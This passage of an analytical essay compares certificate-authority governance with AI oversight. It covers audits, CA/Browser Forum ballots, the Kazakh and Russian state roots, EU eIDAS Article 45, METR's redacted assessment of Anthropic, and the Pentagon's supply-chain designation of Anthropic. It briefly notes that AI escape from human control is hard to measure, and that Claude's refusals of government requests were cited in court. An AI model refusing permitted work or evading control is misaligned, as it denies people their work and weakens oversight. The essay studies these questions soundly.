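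Several of the CAs that failed badly had passed their audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified DigiNotar against an ETSI standard before the break-in. CrossCert, Symantec's Korean partner, issued many of the certificates that started the 2017 investigation of Symantec, and it had WebTrust reports from Ernst & Young's Korean firm. Symantec relied on such reports to supervise its partners, but they did not reveal the faulty certificates that an outside researcher later found in the public logs.

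Root programs can refuse an auditor as well as a CA. In 2016 Mozilla announced that it would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, which had audited WoSign. The lost fees are unlikely to have hurt a firm of that size, but the publicity may have. Mozilla now also asks for evidence of auditors' qualifications, and wants audit reports to list the incidents that were open on its public tracker during the audit period, so that auditors cannot overlook faults that are already public.

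These cases are good evidence that audits miss problems, but not that CAs bought leniency, because an audit of procedures is a poor way to find a hidden intruder, whoever pays for it.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence on the effect of payment, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the reported readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied,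 and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Root programs have adopted only one of those changes, rechecking. Public logs let anyone recheck a CA's certificates, but the CA still chooses and pays its auditor.

### When CAs outvoted the browsers

A proposal to change the Baseline Requirements needs the support of two thirds of the CAs that vote and more than half of the browser makers that vote. Each organisation has one vote, so Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, has no more voting power than a little-known CA.

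Grindal and colleagues tabulated the results of the forum's ballots since 2013. CAs and browser makers both supported 156 proposals and both opposed 15. CAs blocked four proposals that browser makers wanted, and browser makers blocked 11 that CAs wanted. CAs don't appear to run the forum, although the figures leave out any proposal that its supporters dropped because they expected to lose.

The longest fight was over how long a certificate may last, which matters because an attacker can use a stolen key or a bad certificate until the certificate expires. In an early ballot on shorter lifetimes, Let's Encrypt was the only CA in favour. Helme records that the browser makers were also divided, with two votes for, two against and an abstention by Apple. The Forum settled on a limit of 825 days in 2017, but the browser makers still wanted about 13 months.

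Google tried again to shorten certificate lifetimes in August 2019. Sleevi (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, argued that CAs kept misunderstanding the requirements, and that with shorter lifetimes the resulting faulty certificates would expire sooner. Entrust voted against the ballot. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, said Entrust's reasons included the lack of a full security analysis and opposition from customers. In a poll by DigiCert, 81 per cent of the customers who responded opposed the change, and 70 per cent used no automation to replace certificates.

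The table compares the result of the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) with that of its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the vote on 47-day certificates.

| | 2019: limit of 398 days | 2025: limit of 47 days, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| CAs in favour | 11 | 25 |
| CAs against | 20 | 0 |
| CAs abstaining | 2 | 5 |
| Browser makers in favour | 7 | 4 |
| Browser makers against | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

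Abstentions don't count, so the 2019 proposal needed 21 of 31 CA votes and was ten short.

Grindal and colleagues suggest that in 2019 the CAs were defending private interests while the browser makers acted for the public. The DigiCert poll complicates this view, because the CAs voted the way most of the website owners polled wanted. The proposal would have doubled the work for owners who replaced certificates by hand. However, the poll included only owners who chose to answer, and it did not cover the people who visit the websites.

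The CAs' victory didn't last. In early 2020 Apple told the Forum that its devices would reject website certificates issued from 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days. Mozilla and Google followed. CAs could hardly sell certificates that iPhones rejected, so the limit applied across the web in practice, and the Forum added it to the Baseline Requirements that summer.

Certificate Transparency had become mandatory in a similar way. At a meeting in 2014, many CAs worried that logging would slow their sales. Sleevi told them that logging was "certainly not in the interests of some CAs", whose business did not fully align with the safety of Google's users. Browser makers then required logging through their own policies, so the CAs could not vote it down. CAs can delay changes to the Forum's text, but they don't control the lists used to enforce it.

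Apple also proposed the 47-day limit. In 2025, at least six CAs that had opposed a 398-day limit voted for the 47-day one: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. Entrust, SECOM and TWCA, which had also opposed the 398-day limit, abstained.

Some CAs had probably changed their minds, because automatic renewal had become common and the schedule gave customers four years to adapt. But CAs had also learned in 2020 that Apple could impose a limit without them. Voting against the schedule would have achieved little and might have annoyed a company that decides whether they stay in business. The 25 to 0 result is therefore weak evidence that the CAs agreed.

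Shorter lifetimes had also become a sales opportunity. Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates*, a press release welcoming the result, promotes the company's automated renewal products. Rivals find it harder to win over a customer whose renewals run through a CA's own software. Competition from Let's Encrypt, which automates renewal for free, limits how much a CA can charge for such products.

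### Google as judge and competitor

If browser makers can overrule the CAs, the more serious risk is that they use this power to benefit themselves. Mueller calls them the "true root authorities" of the Web PKI because they choose which CAs are at the top of the hierarchy. Google runs the most widely used browser, its root program, a large CA and several of the logs that other CAs need.

Browser makers also helped create the largest CA. According to Grindal and colleagues, two Mozilla employees began the project in 2012 that became Let's Encrypt, together with people from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Mozilla and Google have both helped fund it. Its certificates were valid for only 90 days from the start, so its customers did not have to change anything to meet the 2020 limits that burdened other CAs' customers.

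Commercial CAs can point to several decisions that made their products less attractive. Shorter certificate lifetimes removed much of the convenience of buying a certificate and forgetting about it. In autumn 2019, Chrome and Firefox stopped showing a website's verified company name next to its address, which had been the main visible benefit of the most expensive certificates. Free certificates were unaffected because browsers had never shown a company name for them.

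Google had a security argument for each decision. On company names, its researchers had found that few users noticed whether the name was there. Mozilla and Apple, which do not sell website certificates to the public, reached similar conclusions about names and certificate lifetimes. Google's ban on P-256 keys creates more work for its own CA than for any other. Google also doesn't vote twice in the Forum. In 2025 it voted as a browser maker, and its CA does not appear among the 30 CAs that took part.

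A root program could also punish CAs that vote against it by removing them. Of the 20 CAs that opposed the 2019 ballot, at least four later lost Chrome's trust for new certificates: Chunghwa Telecom, Entrust, Firmaprofesional and TrustCor. So did eMudhra, which had voted yes in 2019 and again in 2025. These numbers are too small to prove retaliation, and there is a more innocent explanation. A CA may resist shorter lifetimes because it is bad at replacing certificates quickly, which also gets CAs into trouble.

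There is better evidence that users gained from the browser makers' power. Grindal and colleagues cite measurements in which more than 12 per cent of certificates issued in 2012 had errors or broke the rules, compared with 0.02 per cent in 2017. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 27 per cent in October 2013 to 79 per cent in July 2023. Free certificates, the new rules and public alarm about surveillance all contributed, so the browser makers were only partly responsible.

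Grindal and colleagues conclude from this record that private companies supplied a public good without a government forcing them to. Everybody, including people who pay nothing, benefits if browsers can tell a real website from a fake. Browser makers had a reason to provide this because people who trust the web use it more. The two-sided votes encouraged compromise, while the browser makers' freedom to act alone kept the CAs from blocking every costly improvement.

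The research is a limited test for capture. Its ten interviewees often attended the Forum's meetings and are likely to think well of an institution to which they have given years of work. American firms supplied about 60 per cent of participants. Grindal and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not examine in depth how well CAs represent website owners or how well browser makers represent users. Website owners and users have no vote, so whether the rules serve them depends largely on how well they are represented.

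Google has a conflict of interest, but the evidence that it has abused its position is weak. A more direct test would compare how its root program responds to the same fault at its own CA and at a competitor.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies have no equivalent of the Baseline Requirements, and they mostly choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists qualities it looks for in an evaluator, such as holding no equity in the company being assessed. In October Anthropic said it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. It was also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

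METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it avoids the most obvious problem with CA audits. It does accept access to the companies' models and free use of them, which it needs for its research as well as its evaluations. A company could therefore still put pressure on METR by withdrawing access.

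METR studied internal data from Anthropic and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks, until late October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

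Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. He wants Congress to demand the full version.

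Readers of a CA's audit report don't see the auditor's evidence either, but they know which published criteria the auditor applied, and a root program can ask questions or reject the audit. Nobody who relies on Anthropic's models has such power over the company or METR. The secrecy may still have been reasonable, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help competitors do the same. But Anthropic decided what was too sensitive, and outsiders cannot judge whether it removed more than necessary.

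METR did not behave like a captured evaluator. It said that Anthropic's public report as a whole understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under two and calling a figure above two plausible.

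METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. But METR thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had found that another of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants. Anthropic could have ended METR's access after that earlier review, but it gave METR more access instead.

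Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that this is enough. He argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that some of them, by METR's own account, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from the work. He also objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

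The last objection is the strongest. Friendship did not stop METR from publishing criticism, but METR can only publish its bad findings. It has no equivalent of Google's power to remove an uncooperative CA from Chrome. An AI company that stops cooperating with METR loses some credibility and can hire another evaluator.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there is little to audit them against. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

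A CA's auditor can establish whether a witness attended a key ceremony, but METR had to estimate a rate of acceleration from evidence that its own staff interpreted differently. A less exact standard makes it easier for an evaluator to give a friendly client the benefit of the doubt, and harder for anyone else to notice. The missing evidence therefore matters more than it would in a WebTrust report.

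### Would licensed verifiers compete on leniency?

Some proposals would replace these voluntary arrangements with a market of licensed private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. Competition among them should produce better and cheaper methods than a government agency could design.

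SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. The bill did not pass that year.

The common fear is that verifiers would compete by being lenient. If every licensed verifier's approval gives a company the same legal protection, the company has little reason to pay for a strict verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for lenient ratings of their mortgage securities. Established CAs complained of a similar "race to the bottom" when cheap domain-validated certificates appeared.

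The weakest-link problem would return as well, since one lenient verifier would be enough to let every developer avoid the strict ones.

Clark and Hadfield answer that the government would monitor the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the required results. This could work for frequent harms, such as leaked customer data, because a lenient verifier's clients would soon have a worse record than others, but it would work badly for rare disasters. If a lenient verifier's clients had a 2 per cent annual chance of causing a catastrophe and a strict verifier's clients had a 1 per cent chance, both groups would most likely go ten years without causing one.

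The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning verifiers at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests. Companies could then no longer choose the most lenient verifier, but the arrangement needs enough qualified verifiers. If there were only three, the government would have trouble withdrawing a licence from any of them, for the same reason that root programs took so long to remove Symantec.

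## What happens when a government wants control of the trusted list?

A government can influence a trusted list more forcefully than an auditor or a CA can, because it can require people by law to accept the list. The four main root programs all belong to American organisations, so a government outside the United States that wants browsers to accept its own CA must persuade a foreign organisation or bypass it.

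Governments want a say in the trusted list for several reasons. Some want to read encrypted traffic, and a state with a root certificate in people's browsers can impersonate any website they visit. Others fear that services such as a tax office or a bank may go offline if a foreign CA revokes their certificates. Another reason is sovereignty. A state decides who may issue passports or run a bank on its territory, yet a company in California decides whose certificates its citizens' browsers accept. Even China depends on this arrangement. When Mueller checked sites under China's .cn domain through a server in Beijing in autumn 2025, foreign CAs had issued most of the certificates, with American CAs especially prominent.

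### Early plans for national CAs

Utah's 1995 law, which made a state agency the top CA, was part of a wider movement. Website certificates still use X.509, a format from a 1988 standard of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. The standard assumed that each country's telephone monopoly would keep a directory of certificate holders, with a national CA at the top. In 1994 the American security expert Santosh Chokhani proposed a four-layer system for the United States under a single national authority. National authorities could then certify one another, or a UN agency could certify them all. Legislators in nearly a dozen American states proposed laws like Utah's. Washington, Florida and California passed theirs, and Malaysia followed.

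Some of these plans would also have given governments access to private keys. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip whose keys the government could retrieve when it wanted to listen in. A White House draft of May 1996 tied the regulation of CAs to this policy, with the aim of "timely, lawful, government decryption access". Under a British proposal, regulated CAs would have checked that customers had deposited their keys.

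These plans failed partly because businesses moved faster. VeriSign and other early CAs found that they did not need a special law because they could settle liability in contracts with their customers. A campaign against the Clipper Chip also made government control of keys politically damaging.

Surveillance is easier to detect when it relies on a state root rather than a deposited key. An agency that holds a copy of someone's key can decrypt their messages without the sender noticing anything unusual, but an agency with only a root has to impersonate the website. Outsiders can collect the false certificate it presents as evidence, as researchers did in Kazakhstan.

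### Kazakhstan tells people to install a root

In November 2015 Kazakhstan amended its communications law to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" on traffic to and from other countries. The government also asked Mozilla to add its root certificate to Firefox. Mozilla refused in 2016 because the certificate authority lacked the required audits and there was evidence of interception, a spokesperson later told the Committee to Protect Journalists. Several organisations sued, and the government dropped the plan.

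Kazakhstan's government tried again on 17 July 2019, this time without needing the browser makers' consent. Internet providers told customers to install the government's root certificate themselves on every phone and computer. One text message warned that customers who did not install it would have trouble reaching some websites.

Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*, worked out how the system operated:

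1. A browser names the site it wants in the first message of a connection, before encryption starts. Equipment on the network of Kazakhtelecom, the largest provider, looked for certain names.
2. When it found one, it replaced the website's certificate with a false one, which chained up to the state root.
3. A browser with that root installed accepted the false certificate and showed the usual padlock. The equipment could then read the traffic before passing it on to the real site.
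4. A browser without the root showed an error. Most of the targeted sites tell browsers never to let users click past such an error, so people who had not installed the root could not open them at all.

The interception system reacted to traffic in both directions, so the researchers could trigger it from abroad by connecting to ordinary servers in Kazakhstan and requesting facebook.com. On 22 July they tried 6,736 servers. Connections from North America were intercepted on the way to 459 of them, about 7 per cent, and connections from a computer inside the country were intercepted on the way to 1,598, or 24 per cent. These figures are shares of network routes, and nobody outside the government knows how many people installed the root certificate or had their messages read.

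Of the 10,000 most popular websites, 37 triggered the interception system. Twenty belonged to Google and seven to Facebook, and most of the others were Russian social networks and email services. The government said the certificate protected people against fraud, hacking and illegal content. Sundara Raman and colleagues thought surveillance was a more likely motive, and the choice of email and messaging sites supports their view. The interception ran on and off for 21 days and stopped on 7 August. According to EFF, the digital rights group, the authorities called it a successful pilot that they might repeat.

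Browsers normally accept any root that a user installs. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) explains that developers need this for testing and companies need it to inspect traffic on their own networks. On 21 August, Google and Mozilla blocked the Kazakh root even on devices whose owners had installed it. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* (2019) argues that people there had no "meaningful choice" about the certificate. This reason is persuasive, even though overriding a user's settings is a serious step, because people who refused the certificate would lose access to Gmail.

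The block came two weeks after the interception had stopped, so it only prevented the government from using the same root again. In December 2020 the government told people in the capital to install a different root, dated February of that year, during a "cyber exercise". This time Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked the root, as Mozilla's *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* (2020) announced on 18 December. An official of the state technical service defended the interception, saying that about 70 per cent of traffic was encrypted and that the state could not otherwise find the prohibited content it had to block.

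The practice continued on a smaller scale. *Kazakhstan* (Kabyshev, Daiyrbekov and colleagues, 2024) reports false certificates for at least 14 sites on at least 19 networks, based on measurements that volunteers collected between 2021 and 2024. The sites included Russian and Kyrgyz news outlets, Pinterest and a file-sharing forum. That list fits the official explanation better than the 2019 list did, although interception still exposes whatever users send to those sites.

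The false certificates came from seven intermediates under four roots. Firefox already blocked the roots that the researchers could identify, but they could not trace two of the intermediates to a root. A government can make a new root in minutes, while browser makers can block it only after somebody reports it. Blocking roots has still made interception much less useful to the state, because a targeted site fails to open in a browser that blocks the root, and the user sends it nothing.

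### Russia builds its own CA

Russia's national CA began as a response to sanctions. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, DigiCert revoked the certificate of VTB, a large state-owned bank. DigiCert and Sectigo also revoked or refused certificates for other Russian organisations, according to Böck, who writes a newsletter on web encryption. Ukraine asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, to revoke Russia's domains and support revoking every certificate for them, but ICANN declined.

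In March 2022 the Russian digital ministry set up a CA as part of Gosuslugi, the state's portal for public services. Sberbank, VTB and the central bank were among the first to use it, and Russian media circulated a list of 198 domains whose owners had been told to use it, Candid.Technology reported.

Two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and VK's Atom, accept the national CA's certificates. Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge do not, unless the user installs the root manually. A bank that relies on the national CA can serve customers who use Yandex Browser, but a supplier abroad or a customer with an ordinary iPhone sees a warning.

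Most Russian websites never needed the national CA. *Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) compared new certificates for Russian domains before the invasion and after the sanctions. Let's Encrypt's share rose from 92 to 99 per cent, while DigiCert's fell from 3.4 per cent to almost zero. The sanctions mainly affected banks, state companies and other organisations on official lists. These organisations are few, but they include some of the services people need most.

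In 2022, RU-CENTER, a large Russian domain registrar, advised customers in sanctioned industries to buy certificates from GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned CA. This worked until June 2026, when GlobalSign began revoking Russian certificates too. CNews' *Рунету объявили войну. Начались массовые отзывы цифровых сертификатов у российских сайтов* (2026) put the number of affected domains at 15,000 to 20,000. Foreign CAs revoked 10,974 certificates between July and November, according to CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026). The two figures are compatible because one certificate can cover several domains.

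CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026) reports that about 1,300 organisations lost certificates, and that some sites which switched to the national CA no longer open properly in most foreign browsers. According to its headline, 11,000 more sites will stop opening, but the article describes only dozens of certificates in the coming wave of revocations. The article attributes the revocations to CA/Browser Forum rules on sanctioned companies, but a CA with business in Europe or America would have had to obey sanctions law in any case.

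The ministry responded in July by urging everyone to install the Russian root. It described the installation as safe, according to Шафирко's (2026) report for state television, *Минцифры рекомендовало переходить на российские сертификаты безопасности*. The certificates are ordinary, but once a user installs a root, the browser normally accepts it for every website, including foreign email services. Russia would then have the same technical power Kazakhstan had. Yandex limited this danger in 2022 by accepting the national certificates only for sites on a published list, but a root installed in Windows has no such limit.

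None of these reports describes interception with the Russian root, and browser makers have not blocked it. Blocking it would be harder than blocking the Kazakh root, because many Russians who have installed it need it to reach their bank. Foreign CAs may have been legally required to revoke the certificates, but each revocation gives more people a reason to install a root that a security service could misuse.

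### The EU writes recognition into law

The EU's dispute with browser makers involves a different kind of state power, because EU member states have courts and independent regulators. The 2014 eIDAS regulation created qualified certificates for website authentication, which name the person or company behind a site. Only CAs approved by a national supervisory body may issue them. Browser makers had no duty to accept these certificates, and accepted them only from CAs already in their root stores.

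In June 2021 the European Commission proposed to change this. Article 45 of its draft would have required browsers to recognise qualified certificates and show the website owner's identity in a user-friendly way. The Commission argued that people should be able to see who runs a website before they trust it with money or personal data, and that a handful of browser companies should not decide whether certificates with a legal status in Europe had any effect.

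The proposed law would also bring back the company names that Chrome and Firefox had dropped in 2019, and European CAs that sell qualified certificates would benefit commercially. Browser makers had an interest too, since they would lose some of their discretion over the list.

Security experts objected to something more serious than the display. In March 2022 a group of them warned that the draft would weaken browsers' security checks. A second open letter, in November 2023, drew signatures from more than 500 scientists and researchers. By then the negotiators' text barred browser makers from imposing requirements on qualified certificates beyond those in the regulation. The letter made three main points:

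- Any member state could approve a CA whose certificates browsers throughout the EU would have to accept for any website, so one government could intercept the traffic of another country's citizens.
- Browser makers could not remove such a CA without the consent of the authorities that had approved it.
- The ban on extra requirements might prevent browsers from insisting on newer protections, such as Certificate Transparency.

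The first point is the weakest-link problem applied to states instead of companies. With 27 supervisory systems, one careless or compromised authority would be enough, so the argument did not depend on expecting France or Germany to spy in this way.

The final regulation, which took effect in May 2024, keeps the duty to recognise qualified certificates and the ban on extra mandatory requirements. But its preamble states that the duty does not affect browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate. The Commission added a formal statement that browsers must support the certificates only to display the owner's identity, and may keep their own rules for encrypted connections.

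A new Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautions against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach. The browser maker can act first, but must then notify the Commission, the supervisory body, the CA and the website's owner in writing. If the supervisory body investigates and lets the certificate keep its status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

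This removed most of the danger the experts had described, but the protection has less legal force than the duty. A preamble guides how courts read a law but cannot override its articles, and the Commission's statement is not binding. A CA could still cite the ban on extra requirements in court to challenge a browser's logging requirement.

The technical standard for applying Article 45 makes such a case less likely. ETSI, the European standards body, allows two designs. In one, a single certificate meets both the EU's rules and the browser's own. In the other, the website has two certificates. The browser checks the first against its root store and uses it to encrypt the connection. It checks the second, a qualified certificate, against the EU's list and uses it only to display the owner's name. A digital signature links the two certificates.

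The Commission adopted its rules on standards for these certificates in December 2025, about seven months late. Developers of Chromium and Firefox have written code for the two-certificate design. In 2026 a website in the EU therefore still needs a certificate from a CA in the browser's root store. An approved CA that loses its place in Chrome, as Netlock and Firmaprofesional did, can still certify a company's name but cannot secure the connection on its own.

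### Legal lists and browser lists

Each EU country publishes a trusted list of the providers it has approved, and the Commission publishes an index that software can use to find all the lists. These lists also cover electronic signatures and timestamps, which have legal force across the EU.

| | EU trusted lists | Browser root stores |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The supervisory body in the provider's own country | Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, each for its own software |
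| Entry | An accredited assessor's report, then a decision, normally within three months | An audit and a review, with no deadline for the decision in Chrome's case |
| Later checks | An audit at least every two years | An audit every year, plus public incident reports |
| Removal | If the provider breaks the rules and does not put matters right in the time allowed | Whenever the root program considers the risk too great |
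| Appeal | National courts | None |
| Speed in an emergency | Depends on the supervisory body | The same day, in eMudhra's case |

The EU's system gives providers many of the protections that Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock lacked when Google removed them from Chrome. A supervisory body has to apply published law to the facts, and a provider that thinks the body made a mistake can ask a judge to overturn the decision. An applicant that meets the requirements is also entitled to a place on the list, whereas Google may refuse any CA without giving a reason.

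The browser lists are much better in an emergency, because no procedure with a hearing could have been as fast as the same-day block on eMudhra's intermediates. A national supervisor may also hesitate to remove a provider that its own country's services depend on. The Dutch government set a precedent when it asked Microsoft to delay its block on DigiNotar. Every member state must accept the others' decisions, so one supervisor's hesitation would also put people in the other 26 countries at risk.

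Article 45a sensibly combines the two systems by letting the browser maker act at once and the supervisor review the decision afterwards. Its weakness is that it does not specify what should happen if the supervisor asks for the block to end but the browser maker still has good evidence of danger.

### Who can refuse whom?

Kazakhstan's government could give orders to every internet provider in the country, but it had no power over the companies that wrote the browsers. This is the best argument for keeping a trusted list outside state control. However, this protection works only if those companies can refuse a government without serious harm to their business. Kazakhstan is a small market for Google and Apple, and they might have found it much harder to refuse a government that could fine them heavily or shut them out of a large market.

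The drawback of the same arrangement is clear in Russia, where banks lost certificates because of decisions made in other countries. The banks' customers had no vote in those decisions and no way to appeal them. Governments elsewhere took notice, and even supporters of the sanctions can understand why. A hospital or tax office in a neutral country depends on the same few CAs and browser makers, and could lose its certificates in some future dispute.

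Interception and foreign cut-offs call for different safeguards. A browser can limit interception by restricting a state CA to its own country's domains, as Google did with the French agency ANSSI. A national root restricted this way could keep local services running but could not impersonate Gmail. The government could still use it to impersonate local news sites, so its certificates would also need to be logged publicly. A country can prepare for a foreign cut-off by making sure essential services have a second CA ready in another jurisdiction, although this helps little when many countries impose the same sanctions.

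An AI registry would involve similar choices. If a government can order every cloud platform to accept the providers it lists, it can also force a compromised or spying provider on customers in its territory. If a few foreign platforms keep the list, a hospital could lose the model it uses because of another country's sanctions. Replacing a model also takes longer than replacing a certificate, because the hospital would have to test the new model on its own work first.

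The EU's two-certificate design suggests a partial answer. A government's list could establish who a provider is and which laws apply to it, while platforms and customers keep the right to refuse a provider on security grounds. Neither side would have to treat the other's approval as proof that a provider is safe.

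## Who can already block or remove an AI provider, and with what checks?

A government can already cut an AI provider off from its customers without a registry. The US government did this to Anthropic twice in 2026, under laws Congress wrote for untrustworthy suppliers and for exports. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter can also drop a provider, but only for their own customers.

The main powers now in force in the United States and the EU differ widely in the notice and the appeal they allow.

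| Power | Holder | Evidence required | Notice | Appeal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Head of a federal agency | Written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and nothing milder is reasonably available | Beforehand, or afterwards if urgent | Federal appeals court in Washington | Anthropic, since March 2026 |
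| Exclusion under section 3252, an older defence procurement law | Secretary of War | Similar, but the threat must come from an "adversary" | Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Federal district court | Anthropic; a judge overturned it in August 2026 |
| Export-control order | Commerce Department | Unpublished in the 2026 case | A letter with immediate effect | Very limited | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
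| Removal from the Validated End User list | Commerce Department, with other departments | Majority vote of a committee | About four months in 2025 | Very limited | Chip plants in China |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | European Commission, through its AI Office | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A chance to respond, unless urgent | EU courts | Enforceable only since August 2026 |

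### Why the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a risk

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and later awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.

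Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

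On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and too valuable to do without.

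Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The four-page memorandum containing the government's whole justification came after both announcements. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March.

### Two courts, two answers

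The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that it should have heard the company before punishing it. The department had first argued that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after delivery. It backed away from this claim because Anthropic has no such access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

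Four weeks later, on 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. The majority opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relies on three facts:

- Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks.
- Such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
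- The company and the department had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

The department therefore could not be sure that Claude would work when needed. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may do so or "otherwise manipulate" it. So the majority could uphold the designation without deciding that Anthropic meant any harm.

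The refusals are weak evidence for a label as serious as "supply-chain risk". In the incident that the government stressed in California, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to almost any of them. The dispute over the operation abroad is a better argument, because an army cannot easily depend on a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. That is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it does not justify forbidding contractors to use Claude for unrelated work.

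CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a supply-chain risk.

The judges also disagreed about timing. The 2018 Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an agency head may act first if there is an urgent national security need. The appeals court thought prompt notice and a fair hearing afterwards were enough. Lin, who was considering the other designation, saw no urgency and noted that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after announcing the ban.

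A hearing held after an exclusion can be slow. Anthropic asked the department to reconsider but received the decision only around 4 June, three months after the notice, according to court filings listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. The exclusion so stayed in force for the 205 days between the notice and the judgment.

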